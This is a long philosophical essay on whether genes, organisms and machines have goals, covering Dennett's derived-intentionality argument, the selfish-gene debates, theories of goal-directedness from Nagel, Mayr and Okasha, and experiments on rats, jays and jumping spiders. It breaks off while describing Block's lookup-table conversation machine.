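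The biologist David Queller replied in an exchange between Godfrey-Smith and reviewers of his 2009 book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). Queller treats the other allele in the pair as part of an allele's environment. Each allele then does badly next to a copy of itself and well next to the other kind, so each does better when it is rare. He doubts that anyone could say what individual people are optimising in this case.

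Queller is right that the gene-level description is accurate and easy to use. But its environments are the three kinds of people under another name, and we have to know how each kind fares before we can say anything about the alleles. The two descriptions again express the same pattern, and this gives no reason to say that the genes have an interest of their own. Sober and Lewontin accepted that selection does act on genes when an allele distorts its own inheritance. In that case, the difference in success is between two alleles inside the same animal, so comparing animals cannot explain it.

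### Selfishness without a self

In *Gene-Juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked Dawkins's language. "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish," she wrote, "any more than atoms can be jealous". She also thought that Dawkins slid from a metaphor about DNA to a claim that human beings are selfish by nature.

Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that biologists define selfishness and altruism by the effects of behaviour, and that he had said so in *The Selfish Gene*. This answers the complaint about genes and atoms but doesn't fully answer the one about people, because Dawkins also wrote in the book that "we are born selfish", a sentence he disowned in the introduction to the 2006 edition. According to Veit, he also came to prefer *The Immortal Gene* as a title, while complaining that philosophers read books "by title only". Dennett calls most of the outrage over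 selfish genes "utterly benighted" and gives Midgley as an example. This seems too harsh, since Dawkins himself withdrew one of the sentences that invited her reading.

In *The Symbolic Gene*, the philosopher Colin McGinn goes further than Dawkins did and argues that genes are literally selfish, though they intend nothing, because they favour their own survival at the expense of others. He thinks this is similar enough to conscious selfishness for the word to apply. But any allele that becomes more common does so at the expense of the alternatives, including an allele for thick fur or for feeding one's sisters. If all such alleles are literally selfish, calling a particular gene selfish adds nothing to saying that it became more common.

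Wilson separates being an agent from having a mind. He defines an agent broadly, as an individual thing with a boundary that causes things to happen. Genes fit this definition, as do proteins, rocks and tectonic plates. He regards talk of what genes want as a "cognitive metaphor", in which people describe mindless things in psychological terms. Veit reports Godfrey-Smith's objection that Wilson's definition would make a carbon atom or a brick an agent.

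The definition may be too broad to be useful, but Wilson is surely right about the metaphor. For a mild realist, that doesn't settle the matter, because the metaphor "the X wants daughters" fits the flies and the metaphor "the X wants sons" does not.

### "Darwinian paranoia"

Godfrey-Smith worried about how such metaphors affect the thinking of people who use them. He borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from the biologist Richard Francis to describe the habit of explaining every outcome of evolution by "reasons, plots, and strategies". He found small hidden agents especially seductive, and listed selfish genes alongside demonic possession and Freud's ego and id. Psychologists have shown that people readily attribute goals even to simple shapes. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which Veit cites, adults watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving around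 and described what the shapes were trying to do.

Dennett called the phrase a "brilliant propaganda stroke". He pointed out that talk of agents occurs all over evolutionary biology, for instance in research on transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves into other parts of the genome. He thought a biologist who describes an arms race between transposons and the genes that suppress them would be astonished to be called paranoid. Dennett also found talk of agents in Godfrey-Smith's own writing, including an approving mention of "the alignment of reproductive interests". Godfrey-Smith conceded that example but said that most of the others, such as one thing "preventing" another, were ordinary descriptions of causes.

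Queller defended gene-level thinking because it is quick. He considered an allele that gives a full sibling one extra offspring and costs a half-sibling three. Weighted by relatedness, the gain is 1/2 and the loss is 3/4, so selection wouldn't favour it. Reaching that answer from a full genetic model takes much longer. He also doubted that small agents are more seductive than large ones, since gods have had a stronger hold on people than imps.

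Godfrey-Smith's best reply is an example from the biologists Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some single-celled organisms make a chemical that helps their neighbours. Allele A makes it one way, and allele B, at a different place in the genome, makes it another way. A cell with both alleles dies, so each producer has only one of them. Suppose that A cells always live next to B cells, and that cells which make nothing live next to each other. If making the chemical lowers a cell's fitness by 1 and raises its neighbour's by 3, every producer gains 2 overall and the other cells gain nothing. Both alleles spread, although A's help never reaches another copy of A.

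Someone who believed that altruism can survive only when a gene helps its own copies would expect A to die out. One could instead describe A and B as partners who both benefit, but Godfrey-Smith answers that this adds nothing to the fact that the two types live together and help each other. The example also brings back the problem from the prisoner's dilemma, because selection and rational choice still disagree when the agent is the gene rather than the organism. An A allele that could choose would stop helping, keep its helpful neighbour and be better off by 1.

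Veit tried to supply the bad examples that Dennett had asked for. His main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When biologists grow it in a beaker of broth, mutants appear that make a glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then stop making the glue but still get the oxygen, and as they multiply the mat collapses. Biologists called these cells "cheats" and saw them as a problem that any group of cells had to solve.

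The biologists Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats could be useful, because they can leave the doomed mat and found new ones, much as eggs and sperm leave a body. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 by comparing groups that reproduced through cheats with groups that had to get rid of them. The groups that reproduced through cheats had higher fitness. Veit argues that the word "cheat" made this idea harder to think of. The biologist Corina Tarnita wants to replace the word with "non-producer".

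This is weak evidence for Godfrey-Smith's view. Veit doesn't show that anyone considered the idea and rejected it because of the word "cheats", and Rainey and Kerr, who did think of it, used that word in the title of their paper. Veit asks whether the mistake was to think about agents at all or only to give these cells the wrong role. The second seems more likely, because one can state the discovery just as easily in the language of agents, by saying that the group needed its cheats.

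The other danger Godfrey-Smith sees is to theory. An agent can have a goal over millions of years only if it lasts that long, at least in the form of copies. He thinks this led Dawkins to suppose that evolution needs long-lived, accurately copied units. It doesn't, because selection can change height without such units if tall parents tend to have tall children. Queller agrees, even though he says he thinks of genes as agents all the time, so the metaphor doesn't mislead everyone who uses it.

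### Which genes have interests

An interest also has to belong to something, and it is often unclear where one gene stops and the next begins. Godfrey-Smith objects that Dawkins's definition counts too many stretches of DNA as genes, since those that qualify can overlap or contain one another. Queller proposes counting the smallest piece that varies, often a single letter of DNA. But there are only four letters, so once a population of such genes has all four, nothing new can appear in it. Whether a letter spreads also depends heavily on the letters around it.

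Queller objects that Godfrey-Smith accepts genes that distort inheritance as individuals even though they have the same defects. Godfrey-Smith replies that many of them have clearer edges than ordinary genes. Some lie in an inverted stretch of chromosome, and the inversion keeps the stretch together by stopping it from swapping pieces with its partner. Transposons move as units. So the genes that we can make distinct predictions about by attributing interests to them also tend to have clear edges, which is the kind of independent support Ladyman asked for.

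The philosophers Desmond and Huneman give a test for when biologists can explain organisms without treating them as agents. An agent is dispensable if an explanation that doesn't mention it can replace the one that does, with no loss of explanatory power. Applied to genes, the test makes the interest of a gene for thick fur dispensable. The same is true of the interest of a single allele that enters 60% of gametes, because "it enters more than its fair share" is as short as an explanation that mentions the interest, and explains as much.

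The t haplotype is a better candidate. Several of its genes impair the swimming of all of a male's sperm, and another gene in the block protects the sperm that carry it. Each effect looks pointless or harmful alone, but together they get the block into more offspring. Saying that the block "wants" this summarises several functions at once. It also lets us predict that an unstudied gene inside the block is more likely to strengthen the transmission bias than to weaken it, and that genes elsewhere in the genome will tend to resist it. A mild realist can keep this attribution because the block's parts work together towards one end, which is also Okasha's reason for keeping such attributions to organisms.

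The same goes for the claim that a fetus's paternal genes want more from the mother than its maternal genes do. The claim covers many genes in many species, and it would be wrong if the paternally active ones usually slowed growth. An instrumentalist can restate it as "selection favoured paternal copies that increased growth". A mild realist has no reason to object, since both sentences describe the same pattern and neither is about what the fetus itself wants.

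## Whether human purposes derive from those of genes

A person who wants lunch seems to have a goal in a fuller sense than a gene does, because she would want lunch even if nobody found it useful to predict her behavior. Many philosophers have concluded that human minds really have goals, while genes, bees and chess computers have them only in a figurative sense.

The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of this view. It concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. A hiker's wish to get warm, for example, is about getting warm. Searle held that her wish has this property intrinsically, while the words "I am cold" in her diary have derived intentionality, because they are about something only when people use them to mean it. He held that lightning has no intentionality, though people talk as if it did when they say it "wants" to reach the ground.

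On this view, a computer is like the diary, because its states get whatever meaning they have from the programmer. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, describes this claim as one of the most influential arguments against thinking machines. Fodor told Dennett that Searle was right about artefacts. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that the computers of his day lacked something essential, because they manipulated symbols without access to what the symbols stood for.

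The usual reply is that a computer's intentionality need not be derived, since some programs acquire abilities that nobody built in. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett instead accepted that the goals of machines are derived and argued that ours are too. He denied that we have what he called "original" intentionality.

### A coin tester in Panama

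Dennett began with an American drinks machine built to accept quarters and reject other objects. A quarter puts its coin tester into a state we can read as "this is a quarter". Some worthless metal discs produce the same state, and we call those cases mistakes. But nothing inside the tester makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and certain discs. Accepting the discs counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

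Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboa from the same metal blanks as US quarters, so an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish the two coins. If someone moves the machine to Panama, the quarter-balboa becomes the right coin and the US quarter becomes the fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett thought that what the machine's state means when it accepts its first coin in Panama depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects one the first time. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though someone may soon notice that it is useful and start using it.

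Dennett expected his opponents to agree with him about the coin tester but not about people. Suppose Jones, who knows horses, travels to a planet where a different species looks just like them. When he sees one of these animals, he may wrongly believe it is a horse, or he may have a new and correct belief about the local species. Dennett's opponents held that there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought Jones is only a more complicated coin tester, and that if interpretation doesn't settle what such a device's state means, nothing does.

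### A robot that protects a sleeper

Dennett's next example is a robot. Suppose you want to see the 25th century and can hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on anyone to look after the capsule for four hundred years, and a fixed shelter couldn't get out of the way of a new motorway. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots that need the same supplies. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Some may be bad for you, for instance if another robot persuades it to sacrifice itself for another cause.

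According to Dennett's opponents, this robot has only derived goals, however well it plans, learns and talks. But Dawkins had described people in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues as follows.

1. If someone designs a machine to serve their interests, its goals are only derived from theirs, however sophisticated it is.
2. Natural selection designed human beings to serve the interests of genes.
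3. The two cases don't differ in any way that affects where the goals come from.
4. Human goals are therefore only derived.

Dennett's opponents supplied the first premise. They can reject it to avoid the conclusion, but then they have to accept that a robot could have goals of its own.

Dretske thought that the robot's states could acquire meanings of their own if it learned from its surroundings, but that they couldn't have such meanings when it was built. Fodor objected that no clear line separates the period in which a state is acquiring its meaning from the period in which the robot can misapply it. Dennett added that natural selection is also a kind of trial and error, so if learning can give a state meaning within one lifetime, selection should be able to do so over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest has learned nothing and surely has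 no idea why it does this, but there is a reason for its behaviour.

The conclusion doesn't imply that people want whatever is good for their genes. The robot can pursue projects that its owner would hate, and people can decide not to have children. Dennett accepted that our interests and those of our genes may diverge.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he was surprised that philosophers dismissed the second premise, because its biology was uncontested. He described the human body as the product of a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes. The quotation marks matter because the sleeper literally wants to wake up in 2401, whereas a gene's interest is only whatever would leave more copies of it. If a gene's "interest" is just a figure of speech, the third premise fails, because we, unlike the robot, would be getting our goals from something that has none.

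Dennett asked how our literal intentionality could depend on the metaphorical intentionality of genes. He answered that natural selection does the designing and genes only benefit from the design. He held that selection's intentionality is as real as ours, although selection represents nothing, and that if anything has original intentionality, selection does.

This answer again treats selection as an agent, Mother Nature, so the objections to doing so still apply. A realist about free-floating rationales can accept only a weaker second premise, that selection favoured parts of the human body and brain because of their effects. This premise implies that selection helps to explain why people have goals. Searle could accept that and still say that evolution produced brains with intrinsic intentionality.

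### Bennett's conditions for a literal goal

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with Dennett that what an animal wants depends partly on how it relates to its surroundings, but denies that it must also depend on the purposes of something else. People attributed beliefs and desires to each other for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

He therefore proposes conditions under which an animal literally has a goal. His example of an animal that digs, climbs and pounces meets them, because food is the only thing its actions have in common and no single mechanism would explain exactly this set of cases. The conditions are not met by a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, because one stimulus and one movement account for everything it does.

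Since animals make mistakes, he adjusts the conditions to allow for cases where no food is available. The situation must only resemble, as far as the animal can tell, others where food is available, and the animal must do what would probably get it food in one of those.

The same method can show which goal an animal has. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call when it sees a leopard. It may want the other monkeys to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If it also calls when the others would use the warning to do something other than climb a tree, that is evidence that it wants them to have the belief.

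The coin tester fails these conditions. It does nothing to get coins, whereas a thermostat at least acts to bring about a certain temperature. Bennett also points out that the wishes of the machine's owners concern its present use, while evolution concerns an animal's origins. The machine's function can change when it is moved to Panama, but an individual animal's evolutionary past is fixed. Dennett replied that he had chosen a very simple device so that nobody would disagree about it. He challenged his critics to say which feature of more complicated cases brings in a different principle.

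Bennett had answered this with the example of an animal that catches flies and sometimes swallows a piece of bark that blows past. It may believe each time that it is catching a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or believe only that it is catching something small and dark, and always be right. To decide which, Dennett would ask why selection favoured the behaviour, whereas Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways but ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies and mistook the bark for one. The coin tester has no other behaviour to look at, so what counts as a mistake has to depend on its owners' wishes.

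This reply is persuasive and gives a reason to reject the first premise of Dennett's argument. The robot would probably meet Bennett's conditions, so its goals would be literal no matter who designed it or why. Bennett says that the difference between animals and artefacts is irrelevant. A worker honeybee, by contrast, might not meet the conditions. If she simply eats any egg that lacks a certain scent, she doesn't literally want the queen's offspring reared, whatever her behaviour evolved to achieve.

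Bennett accepts that his conditions may often leave it unclear exactly what an animal wants. But he sees no reason to infer, as Dennett does, that a meaning may be indeterminate because it is derived. Signal flags on ships get all their meaning from a codebook, yet that meaning can be exact.

### Does selection have any meaning to pass on?

In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, Fodor (1996) argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from the "intensionality" of selection and can't be reduced to it. A statement is intensional, with an s, if replacing one description with another that applies to the same things can make it false. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. Similarly, there was selection for hearts that pump but not for hearts that thump, although they are the same hearts. Dennett had treated this as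 a sign that selection discriminates much as a mind does.

The similarity between selection and a mind seems too weak to support that conclusion. Sober's toy sorts marbles by shape rather than colour, so it discriminates too, but nobody thinks it has anything like a mind. People can also want things that have never existed, such as eternal youth, whereas selection can favour a trait only if some organism has it.

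Dennett replied in *Granny versus mother nature* that Fodor had missed the chief beauty of Darwin's idea, which is that it explains how living things can come gradually from non-living ones, and how meaning can come "by incremental steps, out of the meaningless". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that minds couldn't have evolved. But it counts against calling human purposes derived, because if meaning came from something meaningless, there was no earlier meaning for it to derive from. Similarly, the first cells came from chemicals that weren't alive, and nobody concludes that cells are alive only in a derived sense.

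Nanay makes a similar point about explanation. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but this doesn't make its whiteness derived. He thinks that calling a computer's intentionality derived implies that the programmer's design is enough to explain the computer's function. To say the same of people, Dennett has to show that selection is enough to explain the functions of the human mind. Nanay argues that this claim rests on a misunderstanding of how selection works.

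He begins with Sober's view that selection only eliminates. On this view, if an animal inherited a useful trait that arose by mutation in its mother, the early death of an uncle without the trait doesn't help explain why the animal has it. The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection can help explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations.

A made-up example shows why this could be right. Suppose a trait requires two mutations, each arising in one in a million births, and a million animals are born each generation. If only one newborn inherits the first mutation, the chance that it also gets the second is one in a million. If selection has already spread the first mutation to every animal, an average of one newborn per generation will have both. Selection makes the combination far more likely, even though it produces neither mutation. Nanay doesn't try to settle the dispute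 and says only that Dennett's argument relies on a controversial claim.

His other objection concerns what gives a particular heart its function. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or others of the same type, to do that. But selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, so your heart has the function of pumping only if it belongs to the same type as theirs. Shape can't define the type, since a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent can't define it either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't one. One could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay argues that how recent they must be depends on when the function changed, which would make the explanation of function circular.

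A biologist can probably avoid this circle. She can trace the eagle's forelimbs back through its ancestors, work out how those limbs helped the ancestors reproduce, and find where flying replaced walking, all before deciding what to call the limb or what its function is. If the circularity objection succeeded, biologists also couldn't use selection to explain why hearts are for pumping. Nanay's shirt example supports a better objection, that selection has no purposes of its own to pass on, even if it determines what the mind's functions are.

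### Meaning as a fact about history

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, an essay from about 2000, Ruth Millikan agrees with Dennett that selection is essential to what mental states mean, but she draws a realist conclusion. She treats the design stance as more basic than the intentional stance, reversing Dennett's order.

Millikan asks why anyone should expect an animal that has behaved rationally so far to keep doing so. Suppose the ink marks on one corner of a sheet of paper look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought someone had made it as a map. Similarly, Millikan argues, an animal's rational behaviour is a reason to expect more of it only if selection, or something that selection produced, designed the animal to behave rationally. Bennett would accept learning as a reason too, even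 in an animal that hadn't evolved.

What selection favoured is a matter of historical fact, even if the evidence has disappeared. So for Millikan, what a mental state represents is usually a fact too, and doesn't depend on anyone taking a stance. Her account doesn't require genes to have interests or selection to have beliefs.

It also avoids one argument for the view that meaning is indeterminate. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that translation is always indeterminate. His argument relies on a theory in which each belief gets its meaning from its connections with many others, so an interpreter could reassign many meanings at once and still fit everything the person says and does. Millikan replies that selection has nothing like a network of beliefs to reinterpret in this way.

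She accepts that selection leaves some meanings vague. Selection rules out "dark speck" as the meaning of the signal that makes a frog snap at a fly, but she thinks no principle determines whether the signal means "fly", "food" or something more specific, such as certain proteins.

Selection pressures can also conflict. The peacock's tail is supposedly a compromise between flying and attracting mates, and a signal in the brain might also have to carry slightly different information for two purposes. Unusual conditions can cause confusion too. Someone who looks through a stereoscope sees one picture where there are two, and there may be no answer to which of them she sees. Millikan regards all these problems as local, because they don't make the rest of an animal's mental states indeterminate.

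Dennett thought a strong realist would have to say that even a badly confused person has definite beliefs and desires. Millikan disagrees. A realist can say that some of the person's mental states have no content and others are ambiguous, as long as there is a fact about which are which. Millikan could therefore accept that in some cases there is no answer to whether Ella wanted to die. But the reason would have to lie in Ella's own states, not in two interpreters having predicted her equally well.

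Millikan uses a comparison with digestion to explain a wish to play chess in this way, although no one's ancestors reproduced more because they wanted to play chess. Selection designed her digestive system to digest chips and chocolate mousse, among other things, although it never favoured the ability to digest those foods in particular. Similarly, selection can design a mind that learns, and the states of that mind can represent new things it has learned about. A goal can therefore owe its content to selection in this sense without having anything to do with reproduction.

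A thought experiment of Davidson's raises the main difficulty for Millikan's view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a man. The copy has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on her account it has no beliefs or desires. Millikan replies that such accidents don't happen. She quotes Dennett's remark that physicists who found something that attracted iron but lacked a magnet's structure would have more important worries than what to call it. She adds that it would be foolish to expect accidental rationality to last.

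Whether it would be foolish depends on what we know. If we knew that the copy's brain was exactly like the man's, we would have as much reason to expect the copy to look for dinner as we would have had with the man. A history of selection is usually good evidence about what an animal will do, but this case suggests that an animal could have a goal without such a history. Bennett's conditions concern only how the copy would behave in various situations, so they would allow us to say that it wants dinner.

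## Whether a goal must be represented inside the organism

The Swampman thought experiment, in which a physical copy of a man forms by chance, suggests that a creature could have goals without an evolutionary history. If so, whether it has goals must depend on what it does or what goes on inside it. Definitions based on behaviour tend to imply that marbles have goals, while those based on inner workings tend to imply that tadpoles don't.

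### A marble in a bowl

Nagel tried to define goal-directedness in terms of behaviour. He called behaviour plastic if the system can reach the same end state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. The body's control of the water in the blood is both plastic and persistent. When the blood has too much water, the kidneys remove more of it, and when it has too little, the kidneys remove less and the muscles release more into the blood.

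A marble in a bowl also meets both conditions. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel accepted that without a further condition, nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment doesn't restrict the values of the others.

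In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Bedau tries several readings of this condition and finds that they all fail. If the system must have at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band while gravity pulls on the weight. If two independent forces must restore the end state, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it qualifies.

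Nagel later required that the correction match the disturbance because of how the system is built, and not just because of the laws of nature. His example was a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the weights no longer respond to the engine's speed. But the marble's return also depends on how its system is built, because nothing brings the marble back if someone smashes the bowl.

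Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits no one and nothing. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The physics is unchanged, but the marble's return to the bottom now helps the animal, and it seems natural to say the organ is part of a goal-directed system. He thinks what is good for a plant or an animal is a matter of fact, which people can discover by studying what makes it healthier.

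This excludes the ordinary marble, but biologists would probably measure an organism's good by its survival and reproduction, which makes the test depend on natural selection again. Benefit also seems the wrong test for some human goals, since a smoker who wants another cigarette has a goal even if smoking it benefits nobody.

### Instructions in the genome

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) held that a process is goal-directed if it owes its direction to a program inside the organism. He defined a program as "coded or prearranged information" that leads the process towards a goal. The program is a material thing that exists before the process begins, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. On this view, rivers flowing into the sea and hot iron cooling are not goal-directed, because they result only from natural laws and the properties of the material.

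One critic objected that a stone is also "programmed" to fall, since we can predict that it will. Mayr answered that if a falling stone killed someone, this critic would have to say it was programmed to kill. A program codes for a specific goal, whereas a natural law only describes in general how things end up.

He distinguished closed programs, with complete instructions in the DNA, from open ones, which experience can add to. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow its parent, for example, but has to learn which animal that is. Some programs aren't in the DNA. When a male turkey displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system controls the movements, although his genes helped to build it.

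Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program, so we can't use it to judge whether a process has a goal. Okasha replies that how we find out whether something has a goal is a different question from what gives it one. Okasha is right, but Mayr admitted that biologists infer the program from the behaviour, so they can rarely use his definition to settle a disputed case.

Mayr's treatment of reflexes is also a problem. Nagel had said that the knee jerk is programmed but has no goal. Mayr agreed that some reflexes have goals, such as the blink that protects the eye, but thought that the knee jerk might be a useless by-product of certain nerves, like the sound of the heart. If so, the blink differs from the knee jerk in being useful, not in having a program.

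Okasha's main objection is that genomes don't work like programs. Cells switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings, often because of a trigger from outside the organism. A female honeybee larva, for instance, can become a queen or a worker, depending on what the nurse bees feed her. Mayr could call this an open program. But he also said that the mechanism that starts goal-seeking behaviour is its most important feature, and here the food could be called the starting point as reasonably as the DNA.

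### A state that stands for the endpoint

Okasha thinks part of Mayr's idea may hold without the program. On this version, a process is goal-directed if something inside the system represents the endpoint and helps cause the process. For example, the system can compare the represented state with its actual state and act to reduce the difference. The representation needn't be conscious. Fodor's demand for brain structures that match beliefs is a strict version of the same requirement.

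The proposal explains how an animal can pursue a goal that it can't reach. Salmon recognise their home stream partly by its smell, which they learn when young. If the stream has dried up, a salmon can still be trying to reach it because the salmon remembers the smell. Nagel's conditions fit this case poorly because there is no end state that the fish reliably reaches. They also fit human action poorly, because people often give up a goal at the first obstacle. Okasha suspects that we count human actions as goal-directed because of the intentions behind them, not because they resemble the control of body temperature.

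Development is much harder to fit into this account. A tadpole reliably becomes a frog, but biologists know of no clear representation of a frog inside it that its cells compare with their present arrangement. The cells respond to their neighbours and to chemical signals, and a frog results, much as sharp bars appeared in Dennett's frames although no step specified a bar. Some philosophers have argued that genes represent the features they help produce, but Okasha notes that this is more controversial than saying that brain states represent the world.

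The steam engine is also a problem for the view that a goal must be represented. The philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out in 1995 that a Watt governor never measures the difference between the actual speed and the desired one. The weights swing out and the valve closes. So either the engine has no goal, contrary to what Nagel thought, or a system can have a goal without representing it. Someone who thinks goals must be represented can deny that either the engine or the tadpole has one. That may be right, but it excludes several of the cases that the old debate was meant to explain.

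### Agents without cognition

The philosopher Fermín Fulda rejected the requirement that a goal be represented inside the organism in *Natural Agency* (2017), using bacteria as his test case. *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it facing a random direction. The bacterium tumbles less often if the concentration of an attractive chemical has risen over the last few seconds, so it drifts towards the source.

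Fulda argued that anyone who thinks agency requires cognition must either call bacteria mere automata or credit them with thought. Some biologists accept the second option. Okasha mentions Dennis Bray, who ascribes "knowledge" of their environment to single cells, and Anthony Trewavas, who calls plants intelligent and means it literally. Fulda thought bacteria were too adaptable to be automata but lacked the open-ended flexibility of a thinking animal. He proposed that an agent is anything that can respond as a whole to affordances, which are the opportunities and dangers its surroundings present. On this view, agency comes in degrees and bacteria have a small degree of it.

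But something is an opportunity only for a creature that has a goal or a good of its own, so we need to know the bacterium's goal before we can list its affordances. If the goal is whatever state the bacterium reaches despite disturbances, the marble again counts as having a goal. If the goal is whatever benefits the bacterium, Fulda needs Bedau's notion of value or a history of selection.

The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. "It swims towards whatever its receptors detect as attractive" therefore predicts its movements better than "it wants food", and is hardly longer. The swimming of bacteria gives a mild realist little reason to attribute a goal to them, though it doesn't show that they have none.

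### Food that a rat no longer wants

Researchers who study animal behaviour can change the value of an outcome and see whether the animal changes what it does, which is better than arguing about definitions. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually produce such an aversion by making the rat ill after it eats.

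The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now brought something nasty. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group, both when the two foods had come on separate days and when they had alternated within a session. Both groups had been made ill, and a further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness in general can't explain the difference.

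If training had only linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, the rats' aversion to the food should have made no difference, because that link contains no information about the food. The rats must have stored some information about what pressing the lever would get them. A rat that keeps pressing for a food it now rejects is acting from habit. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after acquiring the aversion, but rats that had made 500 did not.

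Practice doesn't always turn an action into a habit, however. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats for completing a fixed or a random number of presses. Both groups seemed to become more sensitive to the food's value with training. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the number of presses alone whether a rat is pursuing the food.

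Dickinson also requires a goal-directed animal to be sensitive to the causal link between its action and the reward. If an experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. He argues that rats meet this criterion as well. Okasha thinks the criterion is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to work out what would happen if it acted differently. He prefers to attribute goals when behaviour is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. This standard is vaguer, as he admits, and whether a behaviour meets it depends on how hard people have looked for another explanation.

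### Detours, broken wings and hidden food

Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew (1999) studied the rule of thumb that Portia, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, follows on detours. In their laboratory experiments, a spider could see a lure and two walkways, one of which might have a gap. The spider appeared to study both routes before it set out, and then usually took the complete one. But its gaze tended to follow unbroken horizontal lines and turn back at a gap, so it spent more and more time looking along the route that led to the prey. Okasha concludes that the spider is not planning and that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic.

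His verdict now looks too strong. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson published tests of fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider began on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, one containing prey. To reach the prey without crossing water, it had to climb down and take the right one of two walkways. Once it climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to pass the entrance to the wrong walkway first. All fifteen species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one. A simple rule for looking may still determine the choice, but the spider has to retain some result of that looking when the prey is out of sight. A remembered direction would be enough. That is much less than a belief and a desire, but it is something inside the animal that represents a place it is trying to reach.

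Ristau's piping plovers are a harder case. She had some people in distinctive clothes come close to a nest and seem to search for it, while others kept their distance. When these people later walked past, the birds reacted more strongly to those who had seemed to search. When a bird feigned injury and an intruder didn't follow, the bird often came nearer and tried again.

This fits Ristau's conclusion that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. It also fits the possibility that the bird has learned which people are dangerous and inherits a rule for displaying at a certain distance from them. Nobody has found a way to devalue the outcome for a plover, as Adams and Dickinson did for rats, because it is hard to make a parent indifferent to its young.

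Researchers have done this with western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. In a 1998 experiment, Clayton and Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms, which they prefer when fresh. After 4 hours, jays that had learned that worms rot searched mostly where they had hidden worms, but after 124 hours they searched mostly where they had hidden peanuts. Jays that had always found fresh worms kept looking for worms after the longer delay. The experimenters had removed the food before the test, so the birds couldn't smell which sites were worth visiting.

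In 2003 Clayton, Kara Yu and Dickinson tested whether the jays had only learned a rule about how long to wait. The birds hid crickets and then, before returning for them, discovered that crickets now went bad sooner than they had in the past. When they returned, they avoided the places where they had hidden crickets, although they would previously have searched there after the same delay. They had never experienced this place, food and delay together, so they must have combined their memory of where the crickets were with what they had since learned about how quickly crickets go bad.

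The jays also protect their stores from thieves. They prefer to hide food out of sight of other birds, and if another bird has watched them, they move the food later, when they are alone. Nathan Emery and Clayton found in 2001 that only jays that had stolen food themselves moved it. Stealing might simply make a jay more cautious around others, so this result does not show that jays expect others to steal because they would. The experiments on rotting food support a more modest claim, that a jay represents what it has hidden and where, and goes there because it wants to eat it.

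### A machine that looks up its replies

Each of these experiments is designed to distinguish two kinds of inner organisation by finding a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that this might not always be possible. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have written and stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the human judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

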